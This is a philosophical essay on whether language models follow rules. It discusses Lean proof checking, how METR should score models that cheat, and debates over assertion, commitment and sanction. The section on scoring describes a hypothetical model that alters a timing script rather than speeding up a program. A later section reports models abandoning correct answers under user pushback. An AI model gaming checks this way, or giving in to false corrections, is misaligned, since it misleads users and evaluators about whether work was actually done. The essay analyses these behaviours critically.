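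Formal proof checking is the strongest case for making logic the final standard of correctness. The checker's kernel rejects a faulty proof however fluent it is, and no community's agreement can change that result. A machine can also pass with an argument that no person had thought of.

A pragmatist can reply that the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to judge whether the statement matches what they meant. For AlphaProof, people translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand.

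Such a translation is easy to get wrong. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who had ordinary subtraction in mind might claim that (a − b) + b always equals a, and be surprised when the kernel accepts a disproof: (3 − 5) + 5 is 5, not 3. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers agrees with ordinary subtraction when the first number is at least as large as the second and differs otherwise, much as quus differs from plus. Unlike Jones, a user of Lean can look up the definition, but she still has to notice that it isn't the function she meant.

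Mistakes of this kind can also make a problem too easy. In late 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle proved one of the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left behind, and Lean accepted the proof. Mathematicians soon pointed out that Erdős had stated the problem in more than one way, and that Aristotle had proved an easier version. The kernel had made no mistake, but people had to decide which question they wanted answered.

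The pragmatist's reply is right about meaning, but it doesn't show that practice decides whether a proof is valid. Once people have fixed the statement and the rules, their agreement can't make an invalid proof valid. People do choose the rules. Mathematicians who use Lean mostly reason classically, and an intuitionist would reject some of the steps that Lean's kernel allows. The kernel is a program and can have bugs. If someone found one, programmers would correct the kernel by working out what follows from its rules, even if everyone had trusted its results until then.

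### Scoring a model that cheats

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length is the model's time horizon. For this estimate, testers have to decide what counts as completing a task, which becomes difficult when a model cheats.

Suppose a model is asked to make a program faster, and a script times the result. The model alters the timer instead. One could count this run as a failure because the program is no faster, count it as a success because it passed the timing script, or leave it out. If the model cheats often, these choices can give very different time horizons. More information about what the model did wouldn't settle which choice to make, because everyone already agrees on what it did.

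This supports the pragmatist up to a point. The script is a statement of what the task requires, and people have to decide whether passing it counts as doing the task. But they can't decide as they please. Altering a timer doesn't make a program faster, so it is hard to defend counting the run as a success, except to show how high the estimate could go. Someone who wants to know how often they will get the work they asked for should count cheating as failure. Leaving those runs out might make sense for estimating what the model could do if it didn't cheat, but the estimate may be too high, since a model probably cheats more on tasks it can't do honestly.

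When we say a model is "cheating", we treat it as bound by a rule that it broke. When a worn contact makes a calculator show 6 for 2 + 2, we call this a fault and don't accuse the calculator of anything. Philosophers disagree about whether language models are answerable to rules or only conform to them.

### Following rules or only conforming to them

In *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, Sambrotta (2026) defends the view that models only conform. The article he discusses, *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, applies Brandom's theory to language models. On this view, children learn a language from people who hold them to it. A parent who corrects a child treats her as having made a claim she must answer for. Engineers correct models too, but Sambrotta thinks that RLHF and similar methods only adjust a model to reproduce statistical patterns, such as which words usually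 follow which. Even a complicated pattern is still a regularity, and Brandom argued that a norm is more than that.

Sambrotta concludes that chatbots simulate assertion. He suggests calling their statements "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of a claim although nobody has committed to it. He also rejects a more generous comparison with young children, who only partly grasp the norms of inference. In his view, a model responds to a different kind of norm, about which words occur together.

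The way engineers train models doesn't establish this. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a "redescription fallacy", the mistake of inferring that because engineers trained a model to predict words, it can only predict words. The network that adds on a clock shows why this inference fails. Researchers trained it on particular sums, and it acquired a general procedure. Sambrotta could answer that a procedure is still only a regularity. But whatever happens in a child's brain is also only a regularity, so he has to say what else the child has that turns it into following a rule.

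Arai and Tsugawa take nearly the opposite view. They think Brandom's theory fits language models well, because a model gets the meaning of a word from how people reason with it and has no senses to connect the word with the world. They admit several difficulties, including that Brandom's theory is about whole claims, whereas a model processes long lists of numbers that don't divide neatly into claims. They also leave open whether a model can count as rational in Brandom's sense.

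In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton defends a position between these two. He distinguishes norm-sensitivity, the ability to track norms and adjust to them, from norm-responsibility, which requires a speaker to recognise that she is bound by norms and to take responsibility for her commitments. In one of his examples, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower. When the user explains that he meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes that town instead. Leighton thinks the model is really participating in a linguistic practice, though not as a responsible speaker.

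Other philosophers ask whether a model's words refer to anything. A student who knows only that Peano was some mathematician can still talk about Peano, because she got the name from people whose use of it goes back to him. Millière and Buckner report that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) apply the same idea to language models, whose words could refer if the models belong to the right kind of linguistic community. But in Kripke's original account of names, the student must also intend to use the name as her teachers did, and it isn't clear that a model can have that intention. Some philosophers answer that the model's design takes the place of the intention, since engineers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Others deny that the intention is necessary.

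According to Liapis and Panagopoulos, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) likewise hold that a system's outputs can have content even if the system has no mental states. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever went much further and argued that models such as ChatGPT have beliefs, intentions and understanding. They start from ordinary descriptions of what a model does, such as answering a question, and argue that these imply that it has such mental states. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye disagree in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, because they think words get their meaning partly from speakers' intentions.

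Even if a model refers successfully, that doesn't show it follows rules. The word "Oxford" on a signpost refers to Oxford, and the signpost follows no rule. Poibeau argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims, so he turns from reference to assertion, commitment and accountability. Philosophers in this dispute have offered three tests of this kind: whether a speaker accepts correction, whether it keeps its commitments, and whether it is open to sanction.

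### Accepting correction

Language models easily pass the simplest version of this test. In another of Leighton's examples, a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, and the model apologises and agrees. He doesn't count this as genuine revision. Raters rewarded such apologies, so the model learned to produce them, and it might make the same mistake again in a new conversation.

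But forgetting a correction doesn't show that a speaker wasn't following a rule. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, liked to do crosswords. If someone had pointed out a mistake, he could have corrected it and soon forgotten the conversation. Nobody would conclude from this that he had only been conforming to the rules of crosswords.

Models also accept bad corrections, which is a bigger problem. Sharma and colleagues found that the models they tested often gave up a right answer when the user questioned it. If Jones answers 125, hears that the answer is 5 and immediately agrees, her agreement is evidence that she doesn't know how to add. A better test would include as many wrong corrections as right ones and compare how often the model accepted each kind. The comparison would test whether the model responds to the reasons for a correction,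 which matters more to Brandom's account than whether it accepts the correction. Children would do badly on some versions of this test too, especially if an adult corrected them.

### Keeping commitments

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad used Brandom's idea of scorekeeping to test whether a model keeps its commitments. In November 2025, he asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The response listed "genuine comfort" as a possible benefit and psychological dependency as one of the risks, and it recommended regulation over a ban.

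He then asked the model to reconsider the question in harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model accepted that these were serious concerns but kept its conclusion, because governments regulate social media and dating apps and don't ban them. Muhammad objects that it never explained why exploitation of this kind calls only for regulation.

Finally, he told the model to take it as given that long-term studies had found AI companions made people more withdrawn and worsened their mental health. The model acknowledged that this would contradict its claim about comfort and would make a ban easier to defend. But it kept using phrases like "if the data showed" and never said its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model was better at describing how a reasonable speaker would revise her commitments than at revising its own.

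This seems too harsh. A person who hears about alarming studies she can't look up might well say "if that's right, I was wrong about the comfort", and we wouldn't accuse her of avoiding a commitment. Muhammad also concedes that the test is narrow and people often forget what they have said or gloss over a change of mind. One conversation with three prompts can't show how a model usually behaves.

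Leighton relies on comparing a model's answers across conversations. A model may reason to one answer to a moral dilemma, then to the opposite answer when someone rephrases the question in a new conversation, without any sign of a conflict. Many models can now look up their earlier statements, but he doesn't think this makes those statements commitments. For that, a model would have to identify the earlier reasoning as its own, let that reasoning constrain its current answer, and take responsibility for defending, revising or retracting it when the two conflict.

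Some of these conditions are easy to test. Engineers could show a model its two answers and see whether it reconciled them, and whether the result affected what it said next. Leighton thinks a model that passed would still lack awareness of itself as bound by a norm. But Brandom's scorekeepers can hold a speaker to a commitment she doesn't know she has, as Omar held Ruth to the claim that the porpoise was a mammal. Ruth could acknowledge it once he had explained, so perhaps a speaker must at least be capable of acknowledging her commitments. If this capacity shows in what she goes on to say and do, nobody has yet shown that a machine couldn't have it. Leighton says better training won't remove the gap, but he also limits his argument to current kinds of model, so it is unclear how permanent he thinks the gap is.

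It is also harder to say who would have to keep the commitment. When Ruth contradicts what she said last week, Omar can remind her of it. But a company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, each in a different conversation, and replace them all with a new version a few months later. If one copy promises a user something, it isn't obvious whether the promise binds only that copy, every copy of the model, later versions, or the company. People could agree on an answer, but until they do, a scorekeeper doesn't know whose score to change.

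### Being open to sanction

Arai and Tsugawa describe negative feedback in training as a form of sanction. It resembles the beating in Brandom's story of the hut, since both make a behaviour less common. Adjusting a thermostat that overheats a room has the same effect, but nobody considers it a punishment. Barring an offender from the weekly festival is different, because it changes what he may do. People can do something similar to a model, for example by withdrawing its permission to send emails, but the loss then falls on the people who wanted the emails sent.

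In *AI Assertion* (2023), Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a speaker can make assertions only if others can sanction it, and that current language models don't meet this condition. At present, people sanction the companies instead. In 2022, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could apply for a bereavement fare after he had travelled. The airline refused him the refund because its policy didn't allow this. When he took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay.

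The case fits Leighton's view that a chatbot's statements can function as claims while the commitments belong to the people and companies behind it. It also weakens one of Sambrotta's arguments, that chatbots don't usually make assertions on someone else's behalf because usually no identifiable person or organisation is responsible for what they say. In this case there was one, though it is harder to find one when somebody asks a general-purpose chatbot about porpoises.

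*Asymmetric Communication* holds that whether a speaker is open to sanction depends on her position. She can undertake a commitment only if she belongs to a practice in which others can challenge her, sanction her and withdraw her entitlements. The paper holds that no evidence about a model's behaviour could show that the model has such a position, however capable it becomes. It leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine that position.

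People can give a legal position to things that aren't human. Companies sign contracts and pay fines, although they act only through people who understand the contracts. But having a legal position isn't enough to make something a rule-follower. In 1386 a court at Falaise, in Normandy, sentenced a sow to hang for killing a child. The court treated the sow as answerable to the law, but she had neither followed nor broken it, because the law couldn't have changed how she acted. To follow a rule, one must be able to respond to a charge of breaking it, by changing what one does or by showing that the charge is mistaken. Whether a machine can do this is partly a question about its behaviour, so how models respond to good and bad corrections is relevant evidence, even if no amount of such evidence would give a model a place in the practice.
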